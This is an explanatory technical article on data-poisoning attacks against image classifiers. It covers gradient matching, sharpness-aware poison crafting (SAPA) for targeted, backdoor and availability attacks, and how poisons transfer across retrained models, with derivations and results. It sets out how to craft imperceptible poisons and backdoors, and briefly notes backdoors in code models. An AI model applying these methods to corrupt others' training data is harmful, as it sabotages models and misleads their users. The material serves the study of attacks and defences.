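# Loss-landscape sharpness and whether poisoned training data works on retrained or differently regularized models

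## Poisons, surrogate models and the shape of the loss

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker alters some of the training examples, someone else trains a model on the dataset, and the model then makes a mistake the attacker chose in advance. Much training data comes from the public web, so the attacker may only need to post altered images where a dataset builder's software will collect them. The attacker has no access to the model and no control over how its owner trains it.

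Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "bird" or "dog" to a picture. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in the classifier, its weights, until it labels the training pictures correctly. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) give the example of an attacker who wants one particular photograph of a parrot to be labelled "dog". Adding that photograph to the training set under the label "dog" would probably work, but anyone who looked through the pictures would notice. Huang and colleagues instead left the target photograph alone and altered ordinary, correctly labelled photographs of dogs, shifting their colours and pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. With 1% of the collection altered, about 500 dogs, they trained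 60 networks from scratch, six for each of ten target birds, and most of the time the network labelled the bird a dog. On other pictures the networks did about as well as networks trained on the unaltered collection.

The attacker chooses those pixel changes using a stand-in model, called the surrogate. The victim is the model that someone else later trains on the poisoned data. The poison is useful only if it works on the victim.

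### Three goals and the attacker's loss

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the victim model to misclassify one or a few inputs chosen beforehand, for example to label one picture of a parrot as a dog. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a luggage scanner that passes one particular bag as safe. Nobody is likely to notice the attack, because accuracy on other inputs doesn't change.

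A backdoor attack aims to make the victim's model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) gives the example of a symbol printed on a shirt that keeps a vision system from identifying the wearer. The attacker has to both poison the training data and show the trigger to the trained model.

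An availability attack aims to lower the victim's accuracy on clean data in general. Against deep networks, this usually requires changing much or all of the training set. Some papers treat it as a way for people to protect their pictures by making them useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) call such attacks "un-targeted" in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*.

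He and colleagues write each goal as a number that is low when the victim misbehaves as intended. This is the attacker's loss, $Q$. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the error on a single input. For a targeted attack, $Q$ adds up the error on the chosen inputs, measured against the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker would like to see:

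$$Q(\theta)=\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

For a backdoor attack the sum runs over training pictures of the class under attack, each with the trigger $p$ pasted on:

$$Q(\theta)=\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i\oplus p;\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

For an availability attack, $Q(\theta)=-L(\theta;D)$ is the negative of the average error on the clean training set $D$. The attacker would rather use the victim's test data but usually does not have it.

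### The two-level problem and gradient matching

The victim's owner, meanwhile, minimizes the training loss $L$, the average error on whatever training set is at hand. Let $P$ be the poisons and $D+P$ the dataset once they have replaced some of the originals. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\; Q(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D+P).$$

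The attacker chooses the poisons to minimize the loss $Q$ of a model trained to fit the poisoned data as well as possible. Training is an optimization nested inside the attacker's own. The set $\mathcal{C}$ holds the limits on the attacker, for instance that at most 1% of the pictures may change and no pixel by more than 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The model's owner never computes $Q$, and the attacker can influence it only through the weights that training on $D+P$ happens to reach.

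Researchers can get close to the exact answer for linear models but not for deep networks, where finding out how $Q$ responds to a change in one pixel means differentiating through an entire training run. Huang and colleagues approximated the run by looking only two training steps ahead from each of 24 surrogates at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and proposed a method that takes much less.

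Their method is gradient matching. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights against it. If the mislabelled parrot were in the training set, the victim's own training steps would push $Q$ down. The attacker cannot put it there, but can adjust the dogs until their training gradient points the same way as the gradient the parrot would have produced. With the surrogate's weights frozen at $\theta_s$, and $L_P$ for the loss on the poisons under their honest labels, the attacker minimizes

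$$1-\frac{\langle\nabla Q(\theta_s),\,\nabla L_P(\theta_s)\rangle}{\|\nabla Q(\theta_s)\|\,\|\nabla L_P(\theta_s)\|}.$$

This quantity is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. It ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary so much over training that no poison could match them throughout. Geiping and colleagues train one clean surrogate, then start from random pixel changes and improve them for 250 steps, clipping them to the allowed range. They run this optimization from eight random starts and keep the best set. They also crop and flip the poisons at random while crafting them, since victims commonly do the same to their training images.

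They support the method with a proposition that if the victim trains by plain gradient descent with small enough steps, and the gradient of $L$ keeps a positive cosine with the gradient of $Q$, then every step that lowers $L$ also lowers $Q$. The attacker aligns the gradients only at $\theta_s$, but the proposition applies only if they are aligned at nearly every point the victim passes through, and the victim starts from a point the attacker has never seen. Geiping and colleagues call this alignment their strongest assumption. When they tested it on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative during training on clean data. So aligning the gradients at one point also aligns them at others, at least when the victim has the architecture used to make the poisons. How far the alignment extends depends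 on how far from $\theta_s$ the victim ends up.

### Why a retrained model ends somewhere else

The notation $\theta^*\in\arg\min$ does not specify which minimum training reaches. If $L$ were convex and bowl-shaped, every sensible training procedure would reach the same minimum, and the choice of procedure would affect only the speed. But the loss of a deep network is not convex and has a great many minima with nearly the same training loss. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that different optimizers can settle in minima with qualitatively different properties.

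Some of this multiplicity is harmless, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Other differences do change the function. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, and they disagreed about individual images far more than successive snapshots of a single run did. This is a problem for a targeted attack, which depends on how the network classifies one particular image.

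The things that can differ between surrogate and victim do not all matter equally, and they matter for different reasons.

The random seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing both reliably puts the network in a different basin, a separate low region of the training loss. Data order alone matters less once training is under way. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Frankle and colleagues found that after a point early in training, runs that differ only in data order and augmentation stay linearly connected, meaning that the loss rises little along a straight line between their solutions.

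The optimizer affects the kind of solution training finds as well as its position. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on handwritten digits with both stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which follows the gradient on small random batches) and a quasi-Newton method that also uses curvature. The SGD solutions had lower barriers between them, while the quasi-Newton solutions sat in deeper, more isolated minima that were further apart. With early stopping, the two sets still did about equally well on test data. These networks have on the order of ten thousand weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones. The optimizer does affect poisoning in larger networks, however. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two attacks that had originally been tested only on models trained with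 the Adam optimizer, and found that models trained with SGD were significantly harder to poison.

Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that most image training includes, reduced attack success even more in the same benchmark. The attack success rate, which is the share of targets or triggered inputs that the victim classifies as the attacker wants, fell from 92% to 51% for one attack and from 88% to 19% for another. In a small test by Geiping and colleagues, gradient-matching poisons worked every time on victims trained without augmentation but only 32.5% of the time on victims trained with it. When the attackers built augmentation into the crafting, success against augmenting victims rose to 91%. The error bars are wide because each setting had only ten poison-target cases, but the differences between settings are much larger than the error bars.

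The victim's learning-rate schedule, batch size and regularizers (additions to training that hold the weights back or discourage overfitting) can also differ from the attacker's, but here the evidence is more favorable to the attacker. Huang and colleagues crafted poisons under one baseline setting and then varied the victim's learning rate, batch size and regularization. The poisons still worked fairly well, though they lost some effectiveness under augmentation and under large changes of learning rate or batch size. The researchers attribute the poisons' robustness to how they were crafted. Poisons made on a single surrogate overfitted to that surrogate's weights, so the researchers needed a staggered group of surrogates, repeatedly restarted from new random weights, to make poisons that worked on victims in general.

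Changing the architecture is the hardest case for a poison, because two different networks do not have the same set of weights. Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons on a ResNet-18 and tested them over 100 trials on three kinds of victim model.

| Surrogates used for crafting | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
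| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The transfer ratio is success on a victim of another architecture divided by success on a retrained victim of the surrogate's own architecture. With a single surrogate, it is 0.80 on MobileNet-V2 and about 0.18 on VGG11. Using four copies of the same architecture as surrogates did not help on VGG11. Including VGG11 among the surrogates did help, but that no longer tests transfer to an architecture the attacker failed to anticipate.

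### Sharpness, SAM and weight decay

One way to think about a victim that ends up somewhere else is to ask how quickly things change as the weights move. Sharpness puts a number on this. For the training loss, at weights $\theta$ and radius $\rho$, it is

$$S_L(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(\theta+v)-L(\theta),$$

the largest rise in $L$ when the weights move by at most $\rho$ in any direction. A flat minimum is a trained solution around which $L$ rises slowly.

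The interest in flat minima comes from a different problem, how well a model does on data it has not met. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proved a bound of roughly this form: with high probability, the loss on fresh data is at most the worst training loss within distance $\rho$, plus a term that grows with $\|\theta\|^2/\rho^2$. They then turned the bound into a training method, sharpness-aware minimization or SAM, which reduces the loss at the approximately worst nearby weights instead of at the current ones. Each update has two steps. The first computes the gradient $g=\nabla L(\theta)$ on the current batch and moves uphill by a distance of exactly $\rho$:

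$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The second computes the gradient again at the raised point, goes back to $\theta$ and descends with the gradient found there, using learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\hat v).$$

The uphill move only approximates the worst one. It follows the gradient, which is the steepest way up a plane, and the loss is nearly a plane over a small enough distance. Foret and colleagues also drop a second-order term from the exact derivative (in a first trial, keeping it made the results worse). Each step takes two gradient computations instead of one. They found $\rho=0.05$ a solid default. On CIFAR-10, with the longest training and the strongest augmentation, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%. These results are for clean accuracy and don't show whether SAM helps against poisons.

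The other term in the bound, the one with $\|\theta\|^2$, leads to weight decay. Foret and colleagues replace it by a simple penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. The gradient of that penalty is $2\lambda\theta$, so a step of ordinary gradient descent becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-2\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

and the weights shrink by a small fixed fraction each time before the usual update. (Many implementations absorb the factor 2 into $\lambda$.)

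Weight decay complicates comparisons of sharpness because it changes the scale of the weights. Pascanu and colleagues note a long-running dispute over whether "flat" and "sharp" are well-defined, particularly for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, as with some normalization layers. Doubling all the weights of such a network leaves every prediction the same, but a ball of radius 0.05 is then half as large relative to the weights, so the measured sharpness goes down. Shrinking the weights has the opposite effect. Comparing the sharpness of two models therefore means little unless their weights have a similar scale or the measure corrects for it.

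### The training loss and the attacker's loss

Everything in the last few paragraphs concerned $L$. But sharpness is defined for any function of the weights, and an attacker has more reason to care about

$$S_Q(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}Q(\theta+v)-Q(\theta),$$

how badly the poisoning effect can suffer when the weights move a little. He and colleagues build their attack on this quantity and point out that it is distinct from sharpness on the standard loss landscape. It is easy to lose sight of this, because both go by the name "sharpness" and the same two-step trick approximates both.

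In a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, the training loss $L$ can be flat where the attacker's loss $Q$ is sharp. Suppose that near the trained solution $a=b=0$ the losses are $L=0.01(a^2+b^2)$ and $Q=100\,b^2$. Both are zero at the solution, so the model fits the training data perfectly and the attack works perfectly. With $\rho=0.05$, the sharpness of $L$ is 0.000025 and the sharpness of $Q$ is 0.25, ten thousand times as large. The victim's training loss is very flat by the usual measure, but a tiny shift in $b$ would still undo the attack. If the two formulas are exchanged, $L$ has a narrow minimum and $Q$ hardly changes across it.

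The same thing can happen in real networks. In a targeted attack, $Q$ depends on one picture outside the training set, while $L$ is an average over 50,000 training pictures. A change in the weights can therefore flip the prediction on the parrot while barely changing $L$. Fort and colleagues describe a similar effect on a larger scale. Other researchers had shown that curved paths of low training loss connect independently trained networks, and Fort and colleagues report that predictions change considerably along these paths while the loss stays nearly constant.

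The two losses are related. In gradient matching, the attacker shapes the poisons so that, near the surrogate, lowering their training loss also lowers $Q$. But the poisons are typically 1% of the data or less, so they contribute only a small part of $L$, and the relation may be strong near the surrogate and weak at the parameters the victim's training reaches. In an availability attack, $Q$ is the negative of the error on clean data, so training on any clean pictures left in the victim's training set tends to lower $L$ and raise $Q$. The definitions of $L$ and $Q$ don't determine whether a flat $L$ comes with a flat $Q$, or with a low one.

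Two questions follow, and they need different experiments. The first is whether poisons chosen to keep $Q$ low over a whole neighborhood of the surrogate's weights succeed more often on victims with a different seed, optimizer or architecture. The second is whether the poisons stop working if the victim's owner looks for a flat minimum of $L$ with SAM, or uses weight decay or another regularizer.

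## How sharpness-aware poison crafting works

Huang and colleagues made their poisons less dependent on any one surrogate by crafting them against 24 surrogates at different stages of training. The Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack, or SAPA (He et al., ICLR 2024), uses a single surrogate and optimizes the poisons against the weights around it. While making the poisons, attackers apply SAM's uphill move to their loss $Q$, a step they can add to existing attacks. The victim's owner doesn't have to use SAM or know about it.

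### From every possible victim to one neighborhood

The owner's training will stop at some weights where the training loss on the poisoned dataset is low, and the attacker can't know which weights. He and colleagues therefore begin with the set of all such weights,

$$\Theta_P=\{\theta : L(\theta;D+P)\le\tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a small threshold. A cautious attacker assumes that the owner will happen on the member where the attack works worst, and picks the poisons for that case:

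$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta_P}\;Q(\theta).$$

If the attacker could make this maximum low, the attack would work on every model of that architecture that fits the poisoned data, but this is almost certainly infeasible. Foret and colleagues point out that many modern networks can easily memorize their training data. So the owner could, in principle, add the parrot photograph to the poisoned dataset under its correct label and train until the network fits everything. The resulting weights have a low loss on $D+P$, which puts them in $\Theta_P$, and they label the parrot a bird. Weights like these exist for practically any small set of poisons, so the maximum is high whatever the attacker does and can't be used to distinguish good poisons from bad ones. The same construction works against a backdoor, with correctly labelled triggered pictures in place of the parrot. An attacker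 needs poisons that work on the models that training is likely to reach, which are a small part of the models that fit the data.

He and colleagues give up the full set for a different reason, which is that the problem is hard to solve exactly. In their approximation the attacker trains the surrogate on the poisoned data, arrives at weights $\theta^*$, and looks for the worst point only within a distance $\rho$ of them:

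$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta_P}Q(\theta)\;\approx\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}Q(\theta^*+v).$$

They argue that $\theta^*$ has a low training loss and that $\theta^*+v$, being close by, probably has one too. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the search over $v$ involves only $Q$. If the training loss is sharp around $\theta^*$, $L$ may exceed $\tau$ at the worst point for $Q$. The attacker would then be preparing for a model whose loss is too high for any owner to stop training there.

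With the approximation in place, SAPA's objective is

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;Q(\theta^*+v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D+P).$$

Setting $\rho=0$ recovers the ordinary two-level problem. He et al. use $\rho=0.05$ in all their experiments, which also works as a default for SAM. The maximum equals $Q(\theta^*)+S_Q(\theta^*)$, the attacker's loss at the surrogate plus its sharpness there. An attacker who minimizes this sum will accept a somewhat higher $Q$ at the surrogate if $Q$ is flatter around it. He et al. expect this to steer the crafting away from poisoned models whose misbehavior is unstable.

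In the abstract of the conference version, He and colleagues say that SAPA optimizes the poisoning effect on the "(approximately) worst re-trained model". They list the victim's architecture, initialization and training algorithm among the things an attacker can't foresee. But they acknowledge in the paper that the search for $v$ covers only weights of the surrogate's own architecture. They therefore have to show any benefit on other architectures by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the derivation.

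### The step uphill

Finding the exact worst point in a space of millions of weights is out of the question, so the attacker approximates it with SAM's uphill step, computed from the attacker's loss. With $g=\nabla Q(\theta^*)$, the step is

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

He and colleagues take this from Foret and colleagues, who state it for a general way of measuring length, the $p$-norm:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)\,|g|^{q-1}}{\big(\|g\|_q^q\big)^{1/p}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

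For ordinary Euclidean length, $p=q=2$, so the numerator is $g$ and the denominator is $\|g\|$, which gives the short form above. $g$ has to be divided by its norm because multiplying would give a step of length $\rho\|g\|^2$, which is longer than the radius where $Q$ is steep and close to zero where $Q$ is nearly level.

The attacker then uses the gradient of $Q$ at the raised point as the gradient of the worst-case loss. With $Q_S(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}Q(\theta+v)$,

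$$\nabla Q_S(\theta^*)\approx\nabla Q(\theta^*+\hat v).$$

This treats $\hat v$ as a constant, although it changes with $\theta^*$. Doing so would cause no error if $\hat v$ were the exact and only worst move, because the gradient of a maximum would then be the gradient at the maximizing point, with that point held fixed (Danskin's theorem). Since $\hat v$ is only a first-order guess, the formula has some error, which grows with $\rho$ and with the curvature of $Q$.

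### Two poisons and one weight

A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show what the worst-case objective changes. Put the surrogate at $\theta=0$ and let $\rho=0.1$. Two candidate sets of poisons, A and B, give the attacker these losses near the surrogate:

$$Q_A(\theta)=0.10+2\theta+20\theta^2,\qquad Q_B(\theta)=0.20+0.2\theta+2\theta^2.$$

At the surrogate, the loss is 0.10 with A and 0.20 with B, so an attacker who looks only there picks A. The gradients at zero are 2 and 0.2, and scaling each to the radius gives the same step, $\hat v=+0.1$. At $\theta=0.1$, the loss is $0.10+0.20+0.20=0.50$ with A and $0.20+0.02+0.02=0.24$ with B. These are the true maxima within the radius because both curves bend upward and are higher at $0.1$ than at $-0.1$. An attacker who minimizes the worst-case loss therefore picks B. The sharpness of $Q$ is 0.40 for A and 0.04 for B.

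The straight-line estimate $Q(0)+\rho|g|$ gives 0.30 for A and 0.22 for B. It ranks them the same way but misses half of A's rise, so the attacker uses it only to choose a direction, then computes the real loss after a step in that direction.

| Where the victim ends up | $Q$ with A | $Q$ with B | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=-0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| $\theta=0$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
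| $\theta=0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.24 | B |
| Average over $-0.1$ to $0.1$ | 0.17 | 0.21 | A |

A is better for every victim between about $-0.14$ and $0.04$, including one that lands at $-0.1$. This range covers 70% of the neighborhood, and A is also better on average if victims spread evenly over the neighborhood. Choosing B makes the attacker's result 0.10 worse at the surrogate but 0.26 better at the worst point. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where victims tend to land, which the worst-case objective does not include.

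The example also ignores how poisons move $\theta^*$. In a targeted attack, $Q$ is the error on the parrot photograph, which the attacker doesn't alter, so $Q$ is one fixed function of the weights. The poisons can change its value only by changing where training ends. A and B therefore can't produce different curves through the same weight, and $\theta$ has to mean the distance from wherever training on A or B finishes. The same is true of a backdoor attack.

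The attacker has some influence over that finishing point, and it can matter as much as flatness does. Suppose a small adjustment to A moved the trained weight to $-0.05$, the bottom of A's curve. The loss there is 0.05, and the worst loss within 0.1 is 0.25, almost level with B's 0.24. The attacker would have halved the worst case without changing the curvature at all. (At the bottom of the curve the gradient is zero, so the first-order step has no direction to follow, even though the loss rises by 0.20 on either side.)

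### Gradient matching with a shifted target

The targeted version of SAPA builds on gradient matching. The attacker replaces $\nabla Q(\theta_s)$, the gradient at the frozen surrogate, with the one from the raised point and minimizes

$$1-\frac{\langle\nabla Q(\theta_s+\hat v),\,\nabla L(\theta_s;D+P)\rangle}{\|\nabla Q(\theta_s+\hat v)\|\,\|\nabla L(\theta_s;D+P)\|}.$$

Geiping and colleagues define the training gradient over the poisons alone, while He and colleagues define it over the whole poisoned dataset. Clean images contribute little gradient on average at a well-trained surrogate, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. The attacker still computes the training gradient at $\theta_s$ and uses the raised point only for the gradient of $Q$.

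A reasonable argument for this is that Geiping and colleagues' proposition still holds with $Q_S$ in place of $Q$. If the victim's training gradient has a positive cosine with $\nabla Q_S$, a small training step lowers both the training loss and the highest value of $Q$ in the neighborhood. As in the original argument, the weakness is that the attacker aligns the gradients only at $\theta_s$.

The objective concerns $\theta^*$, a model trained on the poisoned data, on which the attack should already work. The targeted algorithm instead starts from a surrogate pretrained on clean data, computes $\hat v$ there once, and then optimizes the poisons with the shifted gradient held fixed. The clean surrogate still classifies the parrot as a bird. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.001, then with the usual logarithmic loss $Q$ is about 6.9, and the uphill step leads to a nearby network that gives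 "dog" an even lower probability. So the attacker prepares for a victim slightly harder to fool than the surrogate. The algorithm never calculates $S_Q(\theta^*)$, which measures how much of a working attack would survive a small change in the weights.

The shift $\hat v$ also doesn't depend on the poisons, because the attacker computes it from the clean surrogate, the target picture and the wrong label, which all stay fixed during crafting. He and colleagues' appendix text describes the shift as part of every crafting step, while their algorithm computes it once. Both give the same vector because the weights and target don't change. An attacker who uses this algorithm to choose between two sets of poisons compares how well each one matches a single fixed direction. The comparison doesn't account for which set would produce a model with a flatter $Q$ around it.

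In practice, then, targeted SAPA is gradient matching toward a slightly different direction. How different depends on the curvature of $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Q$ at $\theta_s$, then

$$\nabla Q(\theta_s+\hat v)\approx g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}.$$

The second term tilts the target toward the weight directions in which $Q$ curves upward most. Suppose there are two weights and $Q=a+b+10b^2$ near a surrogate at $a=b=0$. The ordinary gradient is $(1,1)$. With $\rho=0.05$, the uphill step goes to about $(0.035,0.035)$, where the gradient is $(1,1.71)$. The attacker now wants poisons that push the victim about 1.7 times as hard along $b$ as along $a$. The correction is mild here, since poisons that matched the old direction perfectly would have a cosine of 0.97 with the new one. If $Q$ curved equally in every direction, the new gradient would be longer but point the same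 way, and the attack would not change because the cosine ignores length. The one-weight example can't illustrate this algorithm because only the gradient's direction matters, and with one weight it can only point up or down.

Sharpness-aware crafting adds very little computation to gradient matching, which already takes hundreds of crafting steps. The attacker computes one more gradient on one picture and needs no additional information.

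### Backdoors and the retrained surrogate

For backdoor attacks, He and colleagues add the sharpness-aware step to Sleeper Agent, a 2022 method by Souri and colleagues. There, the attacker also uses gradient matching, and makes imperceptible changes to images of the class they want the victim model to wrongly predict.

Sleeper Agent's attacker doesn't keep one clean surrogate throughout. At intervals the attacker retrains the surrogate on the data as poisoned so far, then goes on adjusting the pictures. In the SAPA version the attacker recomputes the shift at each of these retrainings:

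$$\theta_k\approx\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D+P_k),\qquad \hat v_k=\rho\,\frac{\nabla Q(\theta_k)}{\|\nabla Q(\theta_k)\|},$$

where $P_k$ is the set of poisons at the $k$-th retraining. This is much closer to the objective, since $\theta_k$ is a model trained on poisoned data and the shift goes to a nearby model on which the backdoor works less well. The poisons now influence the shift, though only through the retraining. Between two retrainings the attacker treats both $\theta_k$ and the shifted gradient as fixed, and doesn't work out how a changed pixel would move either one.

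Normalizing the step probably matters most here. Once the poisons begin to work, $Q$ at the retrained surrogate is low and its gradient is small, so a step proportional to the gradient would shrink toward zero. Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the step length at exactly $\rho$, so the attacker looks at a point some distance away, where the backdoor may be weaker and the gradient of $Q$ more informative. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues apply a sharpness-aware perturbation to backdoors in models that process program code.

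### Availability attacks

An availability attack has no target picture or trigger to supply a gradient. He and colleagues modify two existing methods, which have opposite strategies.

In the error-minimizing attack the attacker gives each training picture $x_i$ a small change $\delta_i$ that makes its correct label easy to guess. The changes and a surrogate cooperate to make the training loss as low as possible:

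$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\{\delta_i\}}\;\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The resulting changes correlate strongly with the labels. A victim can fit the training set by reading the label off the added pattern, learns little about what the pictures show, and does badly on clean ones. With SAPA each round of crafting has three stages:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate for several steps on the changed pictures, in the ordinary way.
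2. The attacker freezes the surrogate and the pictures, and finds the move $\hat v$ that most raises the loss on the changed pictures.
3. The attacker improves the changes $\delta_i$ for several steps so that they lower the loss of the shifted model $f(\cdot;\theta+\hat v)$.

Stage 2 is the only addition. It takes the same uphill step as SAM, on the same kind of loss, because the loss on the changed pictures is the training loss $L$ of the poisoned dataset. SAM then changes the weights to reduce the loss at the point this step reaches, while the attacker changes the pixels to reduce it. The attacker therefore controls the sharpness of $L$ on the poisoned data, although He and colleagues define the objective in terms of $Q$, which for an availability attack is the negative of the error on clean data.

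In this version, the shift does work against the attacker. The attacker wants a low loss on the changed pictures, and $\hat v$ leads to a nearby model where that loss is higher, so the pattern has to be easy to use even for a model that has drifted a little. The one-weight example fits this case better than it fits targeted attacks, because the pictures enter the loss directly and two sets of changes can give two different curves around the same weights. But a low loss on the changed pictures is only a proxy for the attacker's goal. By the definition of $Q$, the worst nearby model for the attacker is the one that does best on clean pictures, and the shift that makes the added pattern harder to use doesn't necessarily lead to that model.

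The error-maximizing attack works the other way round. The attacker changes each picture so that a trained surrogate gets it wrong, and leaves the correct label on. A changed dog might look to the network like a frog, and a victim trained on many such pictures learns to associate frog-like features with the label "dog". The attacker's own optimization is a maximization, and in the SAPA version the shift maximizes the same loss:

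$$\max_{\{\delta_i\}}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+v),\,y_i\big).$$

When the attacker maximizes the error over both the changes and the shift, the shift leads to the nearby model on which the changes already work best. To prepare for the worst case, the attacker would have to shift toward the nearby model that the changes fool least, and solve a max-min problem. The two methods can pick different changes. Suppose one set of changes gives an error of 3.0 at the surrogate, ranging from 1.0 to 5.0 within the radius, and another gives 2.5, ranging from 2.3 to 2.7. An attacker using two maxima picks the first set because its highest error is larger (5.0 versus 2.7), while one preparing for the worst case picks the second because its lowest error is larger (2.3 versus 1.0).

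Judged by $Q$, the shift probably goes the wrong way too, since a model that does worse on slightly altered training pictures will usually do worse on the clean ones, which is what the attacker wants. He and colleagues nevertheless report that adding the step to the error-maximizing attack lowers victims' accuracy a little further. Preparing for an unlucky victim can't explain this gain. The attacker may instead benefit from crafting on a model slightly different from the original surrogate, and if so, part of the gain in the other three attacks could come from the same effect.

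## How much sharpness-aware crafting gains on retrained image classifiers

To measure what the sharpness step adds, He and colleagues ran existing attacks with and without it. They crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18, then trained the victims from scratch on the poisoned data for 160 epochs (passes through the training set). They repeated each targeted and backdoor experiment 50 times. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes instead of ten. Some used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Victims also included other architectures, such as VGG11 and the deeper ResNet-50. Besides ordinary training, the researchers tried SAM, the augmentation methods Mix-Up and Cut-Out, and adversarial training.

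### Gains at small budgets

The sharpness step improves targeted attacks most when the attacker's budget is small. The budget limits the share of training images the attacker may alter and how much any pixel may change. On CIFAR-100, with 1% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8 steps out of 255, adding the sharpness step to gradient matching raised its success rate from 62.1% to 86.8%, cutting failures by about two thirds.

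Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 means altering 500 training pictures, which is the size of a whole class. If the poisons all come from the class that the attacker wants the victim to predict, as the dogs did in the parrot example, the attacker has altered every picture of that class. On CIFAR-10, 500 pictures would be a tenth of a class.

Fifty repeats is a modest number. Fifty yes-or-no trials can only give even percentages, so 62.1% and 86.8% must average several outcomes per repeat, for instance several victims trained on the same poisons. That evens out the luck of individual training runs but not the luck of which target pictures came up. An average of 50 numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most about

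$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}},$$

where $p$ is the average. This comes to 6.9 points at 62.1% and 4.8 points at 86.8%. If the researchers drew the targets separately for the two attacks, the standard error of the difference is at most about 8.4 points, and the gain of 24.7 points is three times that. (Using the same targets for both would make the comparison tighter.) So this gain is unlikely to be chance, but a gain of five or ten points in a single setting could be. For gains of that size, the better evidence is whether they keep the same sign across many settings.

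Larger gains at small budgets don't necessarily mean that sharpness matters more there, because attacks with larger budgets are already stronger and have less room to improve. One way to adjust for this is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. In the CIFAR-100 example, the odds rose about fourfold, from 1.64 to 6.58. The same fourfold rise adds quite different amounts to the success rate, depending on how high it was to begin with.

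| Success without the step | Success if the odds rise fourfold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 21 |
| 62.1% | 86.8% | 24.7 |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 |

By this measure, the sharpness step could help an attack that already works 95% of the time just as much, yet raise its success rate too little for 50 repeats to detect. Small budgets are therefore better for comparing attacks.

Another group's experiments on gradient matching show the same ceiling. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, targeted CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and reduced the share of poisoned data step by step. They tested dogs that clean models classify very consistently during training separately from those that clean models classify least consistently.

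| Share of training data poisoned | Success on consistently classified dogs | Success on inconsistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

At 1%, nearly every attack works, so a better method has little room to improve on the others. At 0.1%, results for the two kinds of target differ by 40 points.

### The radius

He et al. also varied the radius from its usual 0.05. Attack success peaks near 0.1 and falls at 0.5. Their other experiments used 0.05, which is below the best value, so the reported gains didn't come from tuning the radius for each setting. An attacker doesn't need to know the ideal radius precisely, though 0.5 is too large.

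The two-weight example from the last section suggests why a large radius hurts. There the attacker's loss was $Q=a+b+10b^2$, the surrogate was at $a=b=0$, and the poisons had to match the gradient at the point reached by the uphill step. Lengthening the step gives:

| Radius | Gradient the poisons must match | Cosine with the gradient at the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | (1, 1.71) | 0.97 |
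| 0.1 | (1, 2.41) | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | (1, 8.07) | 0.79 |

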